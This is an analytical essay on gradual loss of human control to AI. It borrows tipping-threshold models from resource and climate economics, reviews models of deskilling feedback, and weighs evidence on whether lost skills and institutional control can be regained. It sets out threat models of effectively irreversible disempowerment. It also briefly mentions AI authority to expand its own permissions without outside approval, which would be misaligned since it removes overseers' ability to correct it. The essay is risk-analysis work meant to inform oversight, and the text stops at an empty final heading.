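# Unknown Tipping Thresholds and Precaution Against Gradual Loss of Control to AI

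## Taking further steps when the point of no return is unknown

Gradual loss of control to AI happens when people hand decisions over to AI in many small steps, usually for good reasons, and lose the ability to steer important systems and correct their course. Nobody needs to seize control, unlike in the more familiar takeover scenario, where machines outwit or overpower people within a short time.

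A ministry that already uses AI to sort benefit claims might consider letting it decide them, which would be faster and cost less. The ministry could take the job back later if it still had caseworkers who knew the rules and a minister with some reason to care what claimants think. Each transfer of work to AI, in this ministry and in many other offices, slightly weakens that expertise and that incentive, and nobody knows which transfer may be the last that people can take back.

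For fifty years, economists who study rivers, mineral deposits and the climate have worked on decisions in which someone gains from every step and knows that some step may be irreversible, but cannot tell in advance which one. Their models give a way to work out how far to go. It is harder to determine whether handing decisions to AI resembles a warming climate closely enough for the models to apply.

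### A skater on thin ice

Liski and Salanié (2026), in *Catastrophes, delays, and learning*, picture a skater on a frozen lake. She enjoys herself more the farther out she goes, though each extra metre adds less than the one before. The ice also gets thinner, and at some distance the first crack appears. The ice holds for a while, and she can turn back. In their model it eventually breaks anyway, and how badly she fares depends on how far she is from shore when it does.

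The stock is whatever builds up from step to step, such as the skater's distance from the shore or the carbon dioxide in the air. For AI, the stock is the delegation level, Q, which represents how much consequential decision-making people have handed to AI, from 0 (none) to 1 (all). Using a single number is a drastic simplification, but it makes the reasoning easier to follow.

The threshold, S, is the distance at which the ice first cracks. For AI, it is the level of delegation beyond which people can no longer regain control. In the basic model, S is fixed but unknown.

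Liski and Salanié treat the catastrophe as irreversible. It is triggered once the highest stock ever reached exceeds S, and reducing the stock later does not cancel it. Lemoine and Traeger (2012), in *Tipping Points and Ambiguity in the Economics of Climate Change*, give a physical example: once an ice sheet has melted, lowering the temperature does not bring it back on any timescale that matters for policy. The problem could be worse with AI, because people who have lost control may be unable to lower Q at all, whereas the skater past the crack can still control her own legs. The loss from crossing, L, is how much worse the future is than it would have been if people had held delegation where it was.

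The last of the basic terms is the hazard, the chance that the next step crosses the threshold, given that no earlier step did. Suppose the ice will crack at one of ten evenly spaced marks, all equally likely. The first mark carries a risk of one in ten. A skater who has passed five marks safely faces a risk of one in five at the sixth, because only five candidates remain. For a threshold that could lie anywhere along a continuous line, the hazard per unit of Q, or hazard rate, is

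f(Q) / (1 − F(Q)),

where F(Q) is the probability, judged before anyone took a step, that the threshold lies at or below Q, and f(Q) is the corresponding probability density.

This limits what a good track record can show. If harm follows promptly on crossing the threshold, a long run of harmless steps proves that the ground already covered is safe, but not that the next step is. In the example, the risk doubled between the first mark and the sixth although nothing had gone wrong. Other beliefs about the threshold yield a flatter hazard, and the example also assumes that the ice cracks somewhere before the far bank. Lemoine and Traeger note that one can read the probability placed on ground that nobody will ever explore as the chance that there is no tipping point.

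### From a cake of unknown size to the climate

Kemp and Long (2007), in *Extracting Several Resource Deposits of Unknown Size*, trace the underlying problem to 1976 work by the economist Murray Kemp, who asked how fast to eat a cake without knowing its size. The cake stood for an exhaustible resource such as a mineral deposit. The eater learns its size only on reaching the end, a point Kemp called "a moment of sorrow". When the size is known, the best plan is to eat a little less in each period than in the one before, but Kemp showed that this need not hold when the size is unknown. Kumar (2005), in *How to eat a cake of unknown size*, later recast the puzzle in terms of the hazard, the chance that the next slice is the last, and explained why it should normally rise as more of a finite cake is eaten.

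In *Regulating Activities with Catastrophic Environmental Effects*, Cropper (1976) defined a catastrophe as an unforeseen event that reduces society's consumption to zero. She distinguished temporary catastrophes, such as radioactive pollution from a nuclear plant, from irreversible ones, such as accidentally running out of a resource that has no substitute. She treated irreversible catastrophes as simply cutting the future short.

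The current threshold models owe most to two economists, Yacov Tsur and Amos Zemel. Their *Endangered Species and Natural Resource Exploitation* (1994) begins with the Tellico dam in Tennessee. In 1973, when the dam was almost complete, a zoologist discovered a small fish, the snail darter, in the river that the dam was about to turn into a reservoir. The species went on the endangered list and the Supreme Court ruled against the dam. Congress later exempted the project, which was completed in 1979. Soon afterwards the fish turned up in other rivers, where it flourished, so the dam had not doomed the species, but nobody could have known that while the case was in court.

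In their model, farmers and factories draw water from a river, and a species dies out if the water falls below a critical level that biologists can describe only by a probability distribution. The stock here falls towards the threshold instead of rising towards it, but the same reasoning applies. Two years later, Tsur and Zemel (1996) applied it to greenhouse gases in *Accounting for global warming risks* and found that, across a range of pollution levels, the best policy may be to stay at the current level.

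Lemoine and Traeger (2014), in *Watch Your Step*, then added an unknown temperature threshold to a numerical model of the climate and the economy, and found that the possibility of tipping raises the optimal carbon tax. Tsur and Zemel had treated extinction as a fixed penalty, but Lemoine and Traeger calculated the loss from how well people could still do after tipping if they chose the best policies available. Their approach is more useful for thinking about L for AI, because a society that had lost much of its influence might still have some ability to protect itself, or none.

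Recent models treat crossing a tipping point and any harm that follows as separate events. In *Acting in the Darkness* (Guillouet and Martimort, 2026), passing the tipping point raises the probability of a catastrophe but does not immediately cause one.

### Why a visible edge or a slow harm is easier to manage

Many harms grow smoothly. Each additional tonne of some pollutant does slightly more damage than the last, but the damage is visible and cutting back undoes it. A planner can therefore continue until the added harm outweighs the added gain, then cut back a little. Tsur and Zemel, in *Resource Exploitation, Biodiversity and Ecological Events*, call it "relatively simple" to avoid the damage when people can monitor a gradual loss and adjust to it.

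They say the same of a sudden collapse whose trigger people know beforehand. In that case the planner only has to avoid crossing the threshold. In one version of their model, the size of the catastrophe drops out of the calculation, because a planner who knows where the threshold is will never cross it. Li, Crépin and Lindahl (2024), in their review *The Economics of Tipping Points*, report an argument by the economist Karl-Göran Mäler that a little more resilience, or distance from the threshold, is also worth nothing under perfect knowledge and control, since it leaves the risk of a shift unchanged.

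Both simplifications fail when the location of the threshold is unknown. A planner cannot simply stay short of it, because every step into new territory carries some chance of crossing it. Each decision therefore depends on the size of the loss and on beliefs about where the threshold might be. A planner can also cross it by accident while acting sensibly on everything she knows. When harm increases smoothly, the growing damage warns people to slow down, but an unknown threshold may produce no damage until someone has crossed it.

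Tsur and Zemel distinguish events that depend on exploitation alone from chance events, such as a forest fire that may start in any dry summer, whatever the forest's managers did that year. This distinction determines whether it is safe to stay at the current level. If the threshold is fixed but unknown, and crossing it causes harm without delay, a level that people have already reached without triggering anything stays safe for as long as they remain there. The only danger is in moving further, so this is a step hazard. If chance plays a part, danger builds up with time spent at a given level, even when nobody moves further. People cannot escape this state hazard by stopping; they can only reduce it by going back. The basic model includes only a step hazard.

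### How people could lose their influence for good

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) make the case for expecting something of this kind from AI. They first ask why economies, states and cultures serve people as well as they do. Part of their answer is explicit control, which people exercise by voting and by choosing what to buy. The other part is that economies need workers and states need taxpayers, so these systems have had to keep people reasonably well off and cooperative in order to function. Kulveit and colleagues call this implicit alignment, and they argue that the fit between social systems and human interests has been stable only because human participation was necessary.

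AI that does the work better or more cheaply removes the need for human labour. A state that lives mainly on taxes from AI profits has little reason to secure representation for citizens whose labour it no longer needs. This can happen without any official wishing them ill, because firms and governments that keep people involved at a cost fall behind competitors that do not.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that even if people noticed the process, they might not be able to stop it through the institutions they still control, because the losses feed one another. For example, if voters tried to protect jobs through the state, companies that profit from replacing workers would have the motive and the money to influence politicians and public opinion. Each success would make those companies richer and their next attempt easier. The loss of influence could therefore become "effectively irreversible",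 they argue, even if no AI system had sought power and no single transfer had looked like a turning point. In the version for a machine-learning conference, whose title begins with *Position*, they add that making each AI system do what its designers intend would not be enough to prevent this.

The argument depends on the claim that institutions serve human interests only because they need people. Pensioners and children do little paid work, yet many states look after them, which suggests that law, habit and affection also hold institutions to human interests. A defender of the thesis can reply that pensioners vote and children have parents who work, so neither group shows what happens once nearly everyone is dispensable. No society has yet been in that position, so history cannot settle the point. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios, also identifies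 uninterrupted progress in AI as an assumption they share. If progress stalled, much of the pressure to hand the next decision to AI would ease.

The argument is qualitative, which is its more important limit for deciding how far to go. Kulveit and colleagues describe forces that push in one direction and reasons why pushing back gets harder. They do not name a share of jobs, budgets or decisions beyond which recovery fails, or prove that such a point exists, and they list tipping points as an open research question. Mutual reinforcement does not prove that one exists either. Such feedback can produce a sharp threshold, but weaker feedback only makes a smooth decline steeper, and people could reverse a smooth decline with some sacrifice.

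Other descriptions of the danger differ on this point. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes gradual loss of control as an accumulation of smaller disruptions that weakens society's resilience until a critical event sets off a catastrophe. This is close to the picture of a stock and a threshold, although the critical event may depend partly on chance. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) counts surviving people as permanently disempowered only if they have lost meaningful influence and have no realistic means of ever restoring it. It also points out that people routinely delegate while keeping ways to change the objectives and the rules. A patient who lets a surgeon operate, for example, has not lost control of her life. A high level of delegation therefore does not prove that people have lost control, and their ability to reverse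 it matters just as much as the level.

Anyone who has to approve or refuse the next transfer needs to know whether delegation to AI is like the skater's lake, where something accumulates, there is a level beyond which there is no return, and the danger comes from going further. If so, they also need to know how much caution is warranted. An unknown threshold does not by itself rule out the next step, just as thin ice somewhere on a lake does not rule out all skating. The amount of caution depends on the size of L, where the threshold is likely to lie, and what people would give up by stopping now.

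## Deciding what accumulates and whether it has a threshold

The ministry considering AI for benefit claims can use the threshold model only if something accumulates, the danger depends on how much has accumulated, the point of no return doesn't move, and staying at the current level is safe. Economists designed the skater's lake to meet all four conditions. Delegation to AI may meet only some of them, and which ones it meets depends partly on what people choose to count.

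### Four things to count

The simplest choice is the share of tasks that AI does. It runs from 0 to 1, as Q does, and is easy to understand, but it treats all tasks alike. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a framework from Google DeepMind, lists ways in which delegated tasks differ, including how much damage a failure would do, how much freedom the AI has, how closely people monitor it and whether anyone can undo the result. For example, sending an email is harder to undo than drafting one. A ministry could therefore keep full control after handing over nine-tenths of its tasks, if they were all drafting, but lose control by handing over the one-tenth that matters.

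There is also no reliable figure, as of late 2026, for how many tasks people across a whole economy have handed over to AI. *The enrichment paradox* (Park, Kim and Han, 2026), which presents a mathematical model of how people lose skills to AI, assumes that current AI can perform about 70 per cent of cognitive tasks in professional work. That figure is a guess about AI's ability and does not show how many tasks people have actually handed over.

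The length of work that AI can do unsupervised is much better documented. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, reports each model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR estimates how long each task takes a human expert, then fits a curve that predicts a model's chance of success from that length. The horizon was about an hour in March 2025. In METR's November 2026 report, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) put it at up to 27 hours for public models on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. They found that it was doubling about every 3.6 months, which would multiply it by ten in a year.

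The growth rate of AI time horizons is better established than their current length. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reworked the analysis to allow for uncertainty about how long people take. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. If that applies to the newest estimate of 27 hours, the true horizon could be anywhere from 12 to 62 hours. Doublings also don't all represent the same amount of progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

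Most of these tasks are in software, and a benefits office also needs judgement. METR also asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff judged none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Even a perfectly measured time horizon would show only what AI can do alone, which is different from what people let it do alone. A ministry with a very capable model may still have a caseworker read every letter. The time horizon is therefore better evidence of the pressure to delegate than of Q.

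A narrower candidate is the share of AI research done by AI, which matters because it affects how fast everything else on the list changes. The best late-2026 evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports METR's conclusion that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times (RSI is recursive self-improvement, or AI building better AI). METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration, which *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) converts into a speed-up of about 1.7 times from AI alone. Outsiders cannot check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

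The share of research that AI does also differs from the speed-up it produces. If AI did its part instantly and people did the rest at their old pace, a speed-up of 1.7 would mean that AI did about 41 per cent of the work. The share would be higher if AI's part took time or if people spent time checking it. Neither number shows who chooses what to research, which matters more for control than who does the work.

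Shu and Wei (2026), in *AI Safety as Control of Irreversibility*, propose counting authority instead. They single out the authority to make decisions that are very hard to reverse, to directly control critical resources such as weapons, energy systems or large computing clusters, and to expand one's own permissions or abilities without outside approval. Their formula calculates a system's control by multiplying how many decisions it makes, how much each matters, how widely each spreads, and the fraction that take effect and that no one outside can substantively reverse. An AI that only makes recommendations scores zero on the last factor, so its control is zero however many recommendations it makes.

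Authority over decisions comes closest to what people fear losing, but it is the least well measured. Shu and Wei define these quantities without measuring them, and no regular count of such authority exists that is comparable to METR's measurements. An office could start one by recording how many decisions take effect before a person reviews them and how many the reviewers overturn. A caseworker who approves everything the system proposes has only formal authority. For the benefits ministry, Q should mean authority over consequential decisions, with task shares and time horizons as supporting evidence.

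### How lost skill and delegation feed each other

Choosing a measure does not show that it has a threshold. Park and colleagues offer a mechanism that would produce one. Their model follows human capability, H, and the share of tasks that people delegate, D, which resembles Q except that it counts all tasks alike. Both run from 0 to 1. AI capability, K, is fixed, with 1 meaning that AI matches a human expert. When everyone delegates at the average rate, the two equations are

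dH/dt = α(H + ε)(1 − H)(1 − D) − βHD

dD/dt = γ(K − H)(1 − D)D + δD²(1 − D).

In the first equation, people learn at rate α on the tasks they still do themselves, faster if they already know something and more slowly as they approach mastery. They forget at rate β, in proportion to what they delegate. The small constant ε, set at 0.01, lets people who have lost nearly all their skill relearn very slowly. In the second equation, people delegate more when AI is better than they are (at a rate set by γ) and when those around them delegate (at a rate set by δ).

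The equations form a feedback loop. Delegation reduces practice, which reduces skill, and the wider gap between AI and people makes further delegation more attractive. If K is below 1, the system has two stable states. People either delegate nothing and keep all their capability, or delegate everything and have none left. A society's starting point determines which state it reaches.

A dividing line separates the starting points that lead to independence from those that lead to dependence. Solving the equations with the baseline rates (α = 0.05, β = 0.03, γ = δ = 0.5) and an AI capability of 0.85 gives a balance point on that line, where human capability is about 0.94 and delegation is about 0.09. A society that starts with more capability and less delegation than this recovers its independence, while one that starts with less capability and more delegation slides into dependence.

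Park and colleagues emphasise a different threshold. They simulated 100 people over 200 steps, with random variation and with AI failing in 5 per cent of steps, and repeated this for many values of K. Average human capability ended above 0.80 when K was below 0.80, but at 0.59 when K was 0.85, 0.16 when K was 0.90 and 0.05 when K was 0.95. The fall was steepest when K was about 0.85, which they took as the critical AI capability, K*. When they varied the rates of learning, forgetting and adoption and the range of tasks that AI covers, K* stayed between 0.82 and 0.92.

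K* is a level of AI capability, while S, the threshold in the basic model, is a level of delegation. K* also depends on the simulation, because in the equations alone the independent state stays stable until K reaches 1. Park and colleagues attribute the difference to random variation, which pushes some people over the dividing line early. The starting point may also matter, because their simulated people begin with capability of about 0.8 and delegation of about 0.1, which at K = 0.85 is already on the losing side of the balance point. A society with a different history could tip at a different K.

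The feedback loop between delegation and capability creates the threshold. If a law held delegation constant, only the first equation would apply. At the same baseline rates, capability would then settle at about 0.85 with delegation at 0.2, about 0.41 at 0.5, and below 0.01 at 0.8. The loss would be serious, but capability would fall smoothly as the fixed level of delegation rose, with no point at which a slightly larger transfer caused sudden collapse. Whether the model predicts a threshold for the ministry therefore depends on whether officials delegate more as their staff lose skill, or whether some rule stops them.

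### How much the evidence supports a tipping point

Park and colleagues took their forgetting rates from four studies of people. Students who had used GPT-4 freely for four sessions did 17 per cent worse in exams without it. Doctors' detection of precancerous growths fell by 21 per cent after twelve weeks of AI-assisted examinations. Spatial memory fell by about 30 per cent over three years among users of satellite navigation, and 38 per cent of airline pilots failed a test of basic awareness after long use of autopilots.

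Each forgetting rate was calculated from a single number in one study, so the model was bound to fit. The formula used for this step describes steady exponential forgetting and contains no tipping point. The studies are evidence that unused skills fade, which few people doubt, but their results would look the same if the decline were smooth and had no tipping point.

Park and colleagues ran a larger test on school mathematics scores from PISA, an international survey of fifteen-year-olds. They used each country's internet use as a proxy for delegation and fitted three parameters to 102 scores from 15 countries. The model accounted for about 95 per cent of the variation, but they acknowledge that curriculum changes, population shifts and the pandemic could also have lowered scores. The average across OECD countries fell from 500 in 2003 to 472 in 2022, and 17 of those 28 points were lost after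 2018. Internet use is also a loose proxy for handing decisions to AI, and all of these scores predate the wide use of chatbots.

Their own comparison of AI models casts the most doubt on the critical value of 0.85. They estimated K by dividing AI scores by expert human scores on tests of general knowledge, programming, medicine and law. GPT-3.5 averaged 0.57. GPT-4 reached 0.86 in March 2023, and GPT-4.1 reached 0.96 in April 2025. If 0.85 were a reliable warning line, people would have crossed it more than three years ago.

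A defender can answer that skills take years to decay, or that test scores exaggerate what AI can do at work. Park and colleagues treat the scores as upper bounds, and they note that a stricter reading of GPT-4's bar exam result would lower its average to 0.83. Both replies may be right, but they make the number less useful. If the decay takes many years, people could pass the threshold without seeing any harm, and if test scores do not measure K, nobody can tell where AI stands relative to 0.85. The estimate also cannot exceed 1, and GPT-4.1 had already scored 1 on two of the four tests, so it can hardly distinguish between newer models. Park and colleagues reasonably call K* "a model-derived hypothesis rather than an established empirical fact".

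Sahoo (2026), in *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance*, applies a similar idea to institutions and proposes a "reversibility threshold". Beyond this threshold, rebuilding human expertise would cost so much more than relying on AI that no rational institution would pay for it. The threshold is economic, so the ministry might know how to retrain its caseworkers and still never fund the retraining.

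In Sahoo's simulation, delegation reduces an institution's capacity to challenge AI by up to 8 per cent a year, and the capacity shrinks by another 9 per cent a year if nobody uses it. Lower capacity then leads to more delegation. The institution reaches the threshold after 15 to 20 years in the baseline, 8 to 12 if capacity erodes faster and 40 to 50 if it erodes more slowly. A threshold appears in all three cases, and Sahoo takes this as a sign that the threshold does not depend on the chosen rates.

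But the capacity equation has no term for rebuilding. Capacity can only shrink while delegation continues, so it will eventually fall below any level a modeller chooses. The simulation illustrates how long the erosion might take if the assumptions are right, but it cannot show that a threshold exists.

The historical evidence is also weak. Sahoo reports that US federal spending on prevention, such as preparedness and long-term planning, fell from $150 billion in 2007 to $92 billion in 2024, or from 86 to 52 per cent of all federal spending. Those percentages cannot be right for a budget of several trillion dollars. The decline would also show underinvestment in prevention whether or not AI contributed to it.

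### When the threshold moves, or stopping does not help

Even if delegation has a threshold, that threshold may move. In Park and colleagues' equations, the balance point shifts as AI improves. At the baseline rates, it falls from delegation of about 0.17 when K is 0.70 to 0.09 when K is 0.85 and 0.03 when K is 0.95. Over the same range, the human capability needed to stay on the safe side rises from 0.87 to 0.98. A society with human capability of 0.95 and delegation of 0.10 is safe when K is 0.70, but raising K to 0.95 would start it sliding into dependence even if nothing else changed.

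Park and colleagues call the fixed K a limitation, and Sahoo likewise expects the reversibility threshold to depend on how fast AI improves. The threshold could also move outwards, for instance if governments protected training budgets or built better tools for checking AI. The distance between Q and S is then what matters, and it can shrink while Q stays constant. Time horizons are growing tenfold in a year, so an estimate of S made last year is not very reliable.

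The speed of a change can matter more than the level it reaches. In *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) distinguish "state risk", which comes from being at a given level of technology, from "transition risk", which comes from developing it. In their formula, the risk per year depends on the speed of development raised to a power, ζ. The same formula can describe delegation to AI. Delegating twice as fast halves the time a given increase in delegation takes, so if safety policy is held fixed, the total risk over that increase varies with speed to the power ζ − 1.

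If people are going to raise Q from 0.2 to 0.4, they could do it over two years or one. When ζ is 1, the risk is the same either way because it depends only on how far Q rises, as in the step hazard of the basic model. When ζ is 2, raising Q in one year instead of two doubles the total risk. When ζ is 0, the hazard is a pure state hazard, and the faster rise halves the risk because people are exposed for less time. No data yet show which value fits delegation to AI.

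Speed may also have a sharp threshold. If a country's auditors can properly examine ten newly automated services a year, they can keep up indefinitely when eight are added annually. At twelve, a backlog accumulates by two services a year, however many the country has already automated. A limit on the number of transfers each year would control this backlog more directly than a cap on Q.

A state hazard can grow large even if each single action is very unlikely to do harm. In a formula that Shu and Wei use, if each AI action has a probability p of contributing to an irreversible loss, and the actions are independent, the chance of at least one such loss in N actions is

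1 − (1 − p)^N.

If p is one in a million and AI carries out 100,000 consequential actions a year, the chance of an irreversible loss is about 10 per cent in the first year and 63 per cent over ten years, even if nobody delegates anything further. Failures that share a cause would cluster, which lowers the chance of having at least one but makes a bad year worse. The ministry could reduce this risk by taking decisions back or by checking them better.

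Trammell and Aschenbrenner draw a more surprising conclusion about state risk. If each year at the present level carries some danger and safer levels lie ahead, staying at the present level forever makes a catastrophe certain, so it is better to pass through the dangerous period quickly. Applying this argument to delegation would require some reason to think that handing over more decisions eventually makes people safer, perhaps because AI becomes very good at checking other AI. The fear about gradual loss of control is that handing over more decisions makes people less safe. The case for hurrying therefore does not apply to delegation unless someone can describe the safer state and explain how people would keep their influence on the way there.

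### The case against a single threshold

Some people would object to looking for S at all. They would argue that organisations adopt AI slowly, each in its own way, and change course when something goes wrong, so society faces many small, mostly reversible choices and no single tipping point.

Some evidence suggests that adoption is slow. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared time horizons extrapolated from benchmarks with the lengths of task that AI completes in research work inside OpenAI and Google. At a success rate of 80 per cent, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. If AI companies see such a gap in their own research, a benefits office with old databases and a legal duty to explain its decisions may see a wider one. But slow adoption only delays reaching a threshold, if there is one, and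 the extra time helps people notice trouble only if the trouble is visible.

The division into domains is a stronger objection. Calculators beat everyone at arithmetic without making people helpless, which Park and colleagues attribute to the narrow scope of calculators. A country that could no longer navigate without satellites could still run its courts. If each domain has its own threshold, people who cross one still have influence in other domains, which they can use to repair the damage. An average Q for the whole economy would then hide an important difference, since a value of 0.4 could mean moderate delegation everywhere or complete delegation in two-fifths of domains and none in the rest.

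Domains may not stay separate, however. Park and colleagues extended their model to two skills and let people put the time saved on one into the other. This helped while AI was good at only one skill, but people lost both once AI was good at both. Shu and Wei also argue that work tends to flow towards whichever system is already fast, cheap and well connected, so many domains could come to depend on the same few systems. Kulveit and colleagues likewise argue that losses can feed one another. None of this proves that a common threshold exists, but it means counting domains one by one could understate the danger.

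Adjustment is possible too, though it may not restore what people had. In Park and colleagues' simulations, requiring people to do a fifth of their tasks without AI nearly doubled their final capability when K was 0.90, from 0.16 to 0.31, but most of the skill was still lost. Adjustment also depends on someone having the authority and a reason to order it, and gradual loss of control would erode both. The objection is therefore strongest for a service that several offices provide independently and that any of them could take back within months. It is weakest where many services rely on one supplier and no office keeps its own staff.

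The case for one fixed threshold covering all of society is weak. Thresholds are more plausible in particular domains, especially where officials delegate more as their staff lose skill and where AI has authority over decisions that are hard to reverse. For such a domain, an assessor can treat S as fixed for the few months between reviews and estimate how much risk the next step adds. Any state hazard needs a separate entry in the assessment.

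## Judging whether lost control could be regained

A real service has a threshold like S, with no way back beyond it, only if people cannot regain control after a mistake. If the ministry could return benefit claims to its caseworkers a year after discovering that the AI had gone wrong, crossing the threshold would lead to one bad year. Otherwise, every later year would be worse too.

Official definitions of loss of control differ on whether it can be reversed. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, found that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI leaves this open. Two expert documents, the International AI Safety Report and the Singapore Consensus, describe a situation with no clear way to regain control. Stix and colleagues distinguish "bounded" loss of control, which people can contain at great cost, from "strict" loss of control,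 which is permanent and as severe as human extinction. They exclude human disempowerment because they consider it too uncertain, so their scheme doesn't cover a society that lives comfortably but never takes back decision-making from AI.

### Impossible, too costly or unwanted

Control is physically impossible to recover if people lack something that no amount of money or effort could supply in time. For example, nobody may be left who can run a power grid by hand, or the AI may run on so many machines that nobody can switch it off. The clearest proof would be a determined attempt to regain control that failed despite ample money and legal authority. That proof would come too late, so an assessor has to check beforehand for staff, manuals, spare equipment and a working way to disconnect the system. One successful recovery of a service under realistic conditions would show that regaining control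 of that service is physically possible.

Control can also be too expensive to recover, which is the kind of irreversibility behind Sahoo's reversibility threshold. The evidence would be a costed plan for the changeover, including wages, training and slower service, compared with what the government has spent on past emergencies. The answer can change with the stakes, since a treasury that refuses to fund caseworkers in an ordinary year may find the money after the AI has wrongly stopped a million payments.

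In other cases people could take control back with tolerable expense and disruption, but nobody with the power to do so wants to. The minister likes the savings, the supplier wants to keep the contract and most claimants like a quick answer. An assessor would ask who gains from the arrangement, whether a court, an auditor or the voters could force a return to human decisions, and whether they have ever done so.

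People who don't want to change an arrangement still have control over it as long as they could change their minds later and get their way. If claimants who object have no way to make any official care, that control has been lost.

Unwillingness to regain control can turn into inability over time. An office that does not want its caseworkers back stops training new ones, later finds it too expensive to hire replacements, and after a generation has nobody who remembers how to do the work.

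### Whether lost skills come back

Most of the evidence concerns skills, which affect whether a recovery is possible and how difficult it is. The best-known study comes from medicine. In late 2021, four Polish clinics introduced AI that marks possible growths on the screen during a colonoscopy. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared unaided examinations before and after the AI arrived, which was possible because the clinics used it only on some days. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. They found at least one adenoma, a precancerous growth, in 28.4 per cent of 795 examinations in the three months before, and in 22.4 per cent of 648 unaided examinations in the three months after. The margin of error for this fall runs from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points.

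Lost skill may not explain the whole fall. Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026) note in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, a review of how AI affects human abilities, that the two groups of patients differed and that nobody recorded how long the doctors spent inspecting the bowel. Detection of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, did not fall. Poland also suspended its screening programme in January 2022, so the clinics took more patients from their waiting lists and performed almost twice as many examinations. Even with the AI on, the doctors found adenomas in only 25.3 per cent of examinations, a lower rate than before the AI was introduced. Either the AI made up for only part of the lost skill, or something else had changed as well.

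Budzyń and colleagues could not measure recovery, because the doctors went on using AI on other days. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, found no other study with direct evidence on whether clinicians keep their skills after exposure to AI.

A trial published in June 2026 tested doctors after AI was taken away. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors at three Norwegian clinics through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The six experienced doctors found at least one growth of 5 millimetres or more in 28.3 per cent of examinations before using AI, 26.7 per cent while using it and 27.2 per cent afterwards. For the seven less experienced doctors, the rate rose from 31.9 per cent to 39.5 per cent with AI, then fell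 to 36.3 per cent without it. After adjustment for differences between patients, their final rate was about the same as their first.

Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the decline in Poland may have been temporary. Their results are consistent with that, but they did not test the doctors unaided during the months when they were using AI, so the doctors may have lost some skill and regained it, or may never have lost any. The results also do not rule out a lasting loss, since the margin of error for the experienced doctors includes a fall from 28 to about 23 per cent.

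AI help can interfere with learning. In *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning*, Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned nearly a thousand high-school students to practise mathematics with one of two GPT-4 tutors or without AI. Compared with practice without AI, grades were 48 per cent higher with an ordinary chat interface and 127 per cent higher with a version designed to give hints and protect learning. When the students worked alone, those who had used the ordinary interface scored 17 per cent lower than those who had practised without AI. The safeguards in the other version largely removed this harm.

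In the working-paper version, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, Bastani and colleagues explain that students took the unaided exam at the end of each study session. The 17 per cent figure therefore mostly measures what students failed to learn that day and does not show whether they caught up later. Park and colleagues cite the students with the safeguarded tutor as having "recovered fully", but those students had never fallen behind.

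Two papers from 2026 found similar effects within a single sitting. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* reports randomised experiments with 1,222 people. Participants who lost access to AI after using it for 10 to 15 minutes did worse and gave up more often than people who had never had it. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, people who asked AI for help with logic puzzles did worse afterwards than those who did not. How much reasoning they did themselves mattered more than how often they asked. A drop after a quarter of an hour is more likely to reflect habit or motivation than the loss of an established skill, and neither paper shows how long it lasts.

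Pilots have worked with automation for much longer. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) put 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator and took away different parts of the automation. The pilots could still scan their instruments and handle the controls fairly well, but they had more trouble keeping track of where they were and what came next. Only one navigated the whole exercise, from arrival to an abandoned landing, without a significant error. When the experimenters gave the pilots a faulty altimeter and disabled the warning, all 16 remarked that something was wrong, but only 11 checked the other instruments, and 12 strayed from their assigned altitude.

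Casner and colleagues had no earlier scores for the same pilots, so they could not measure how far anyone's skill had declined, and they did not retrain anyone to see whether it returned. Their results do give some reason to doubt retraining, since pilots who said they sometimes practised dealing with puzzling instrument readings handled the failures no better than the rest. This may be because airlines rehearse only a few familiar faults.

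None of these studies followed the same people through a measured decline and recovery, but the indirect evidence is mildly hopeful. In *Flying the Needles* (2016), a test of 126 airline pilots, recent practice was a better predictor of how well pilots flew by hand than total experience was. Although this compares different pilots, it suggests that people can keep a skill, and perhaps regain it, by practising. *AI as Teammate* (2026), a paper on medical training, treats restoring the lost practice as the obvious remedy in principle. Restoring practice cannot help people who never learned the skill, who will make up a growing share of any profession that trains with AI from the start.

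Past technologies also give some reason to doubt permanent decline. Margondai and colleagues cite two reviews, of 79 and 54 classroom studies, which found that calculators improved students' mathematical skills. They add that AI might differ because it takes over the reasoning as well as the arithmetic. This is plausible, but there is little evidence for it so far.

### Why a society's control differs from a person's skill

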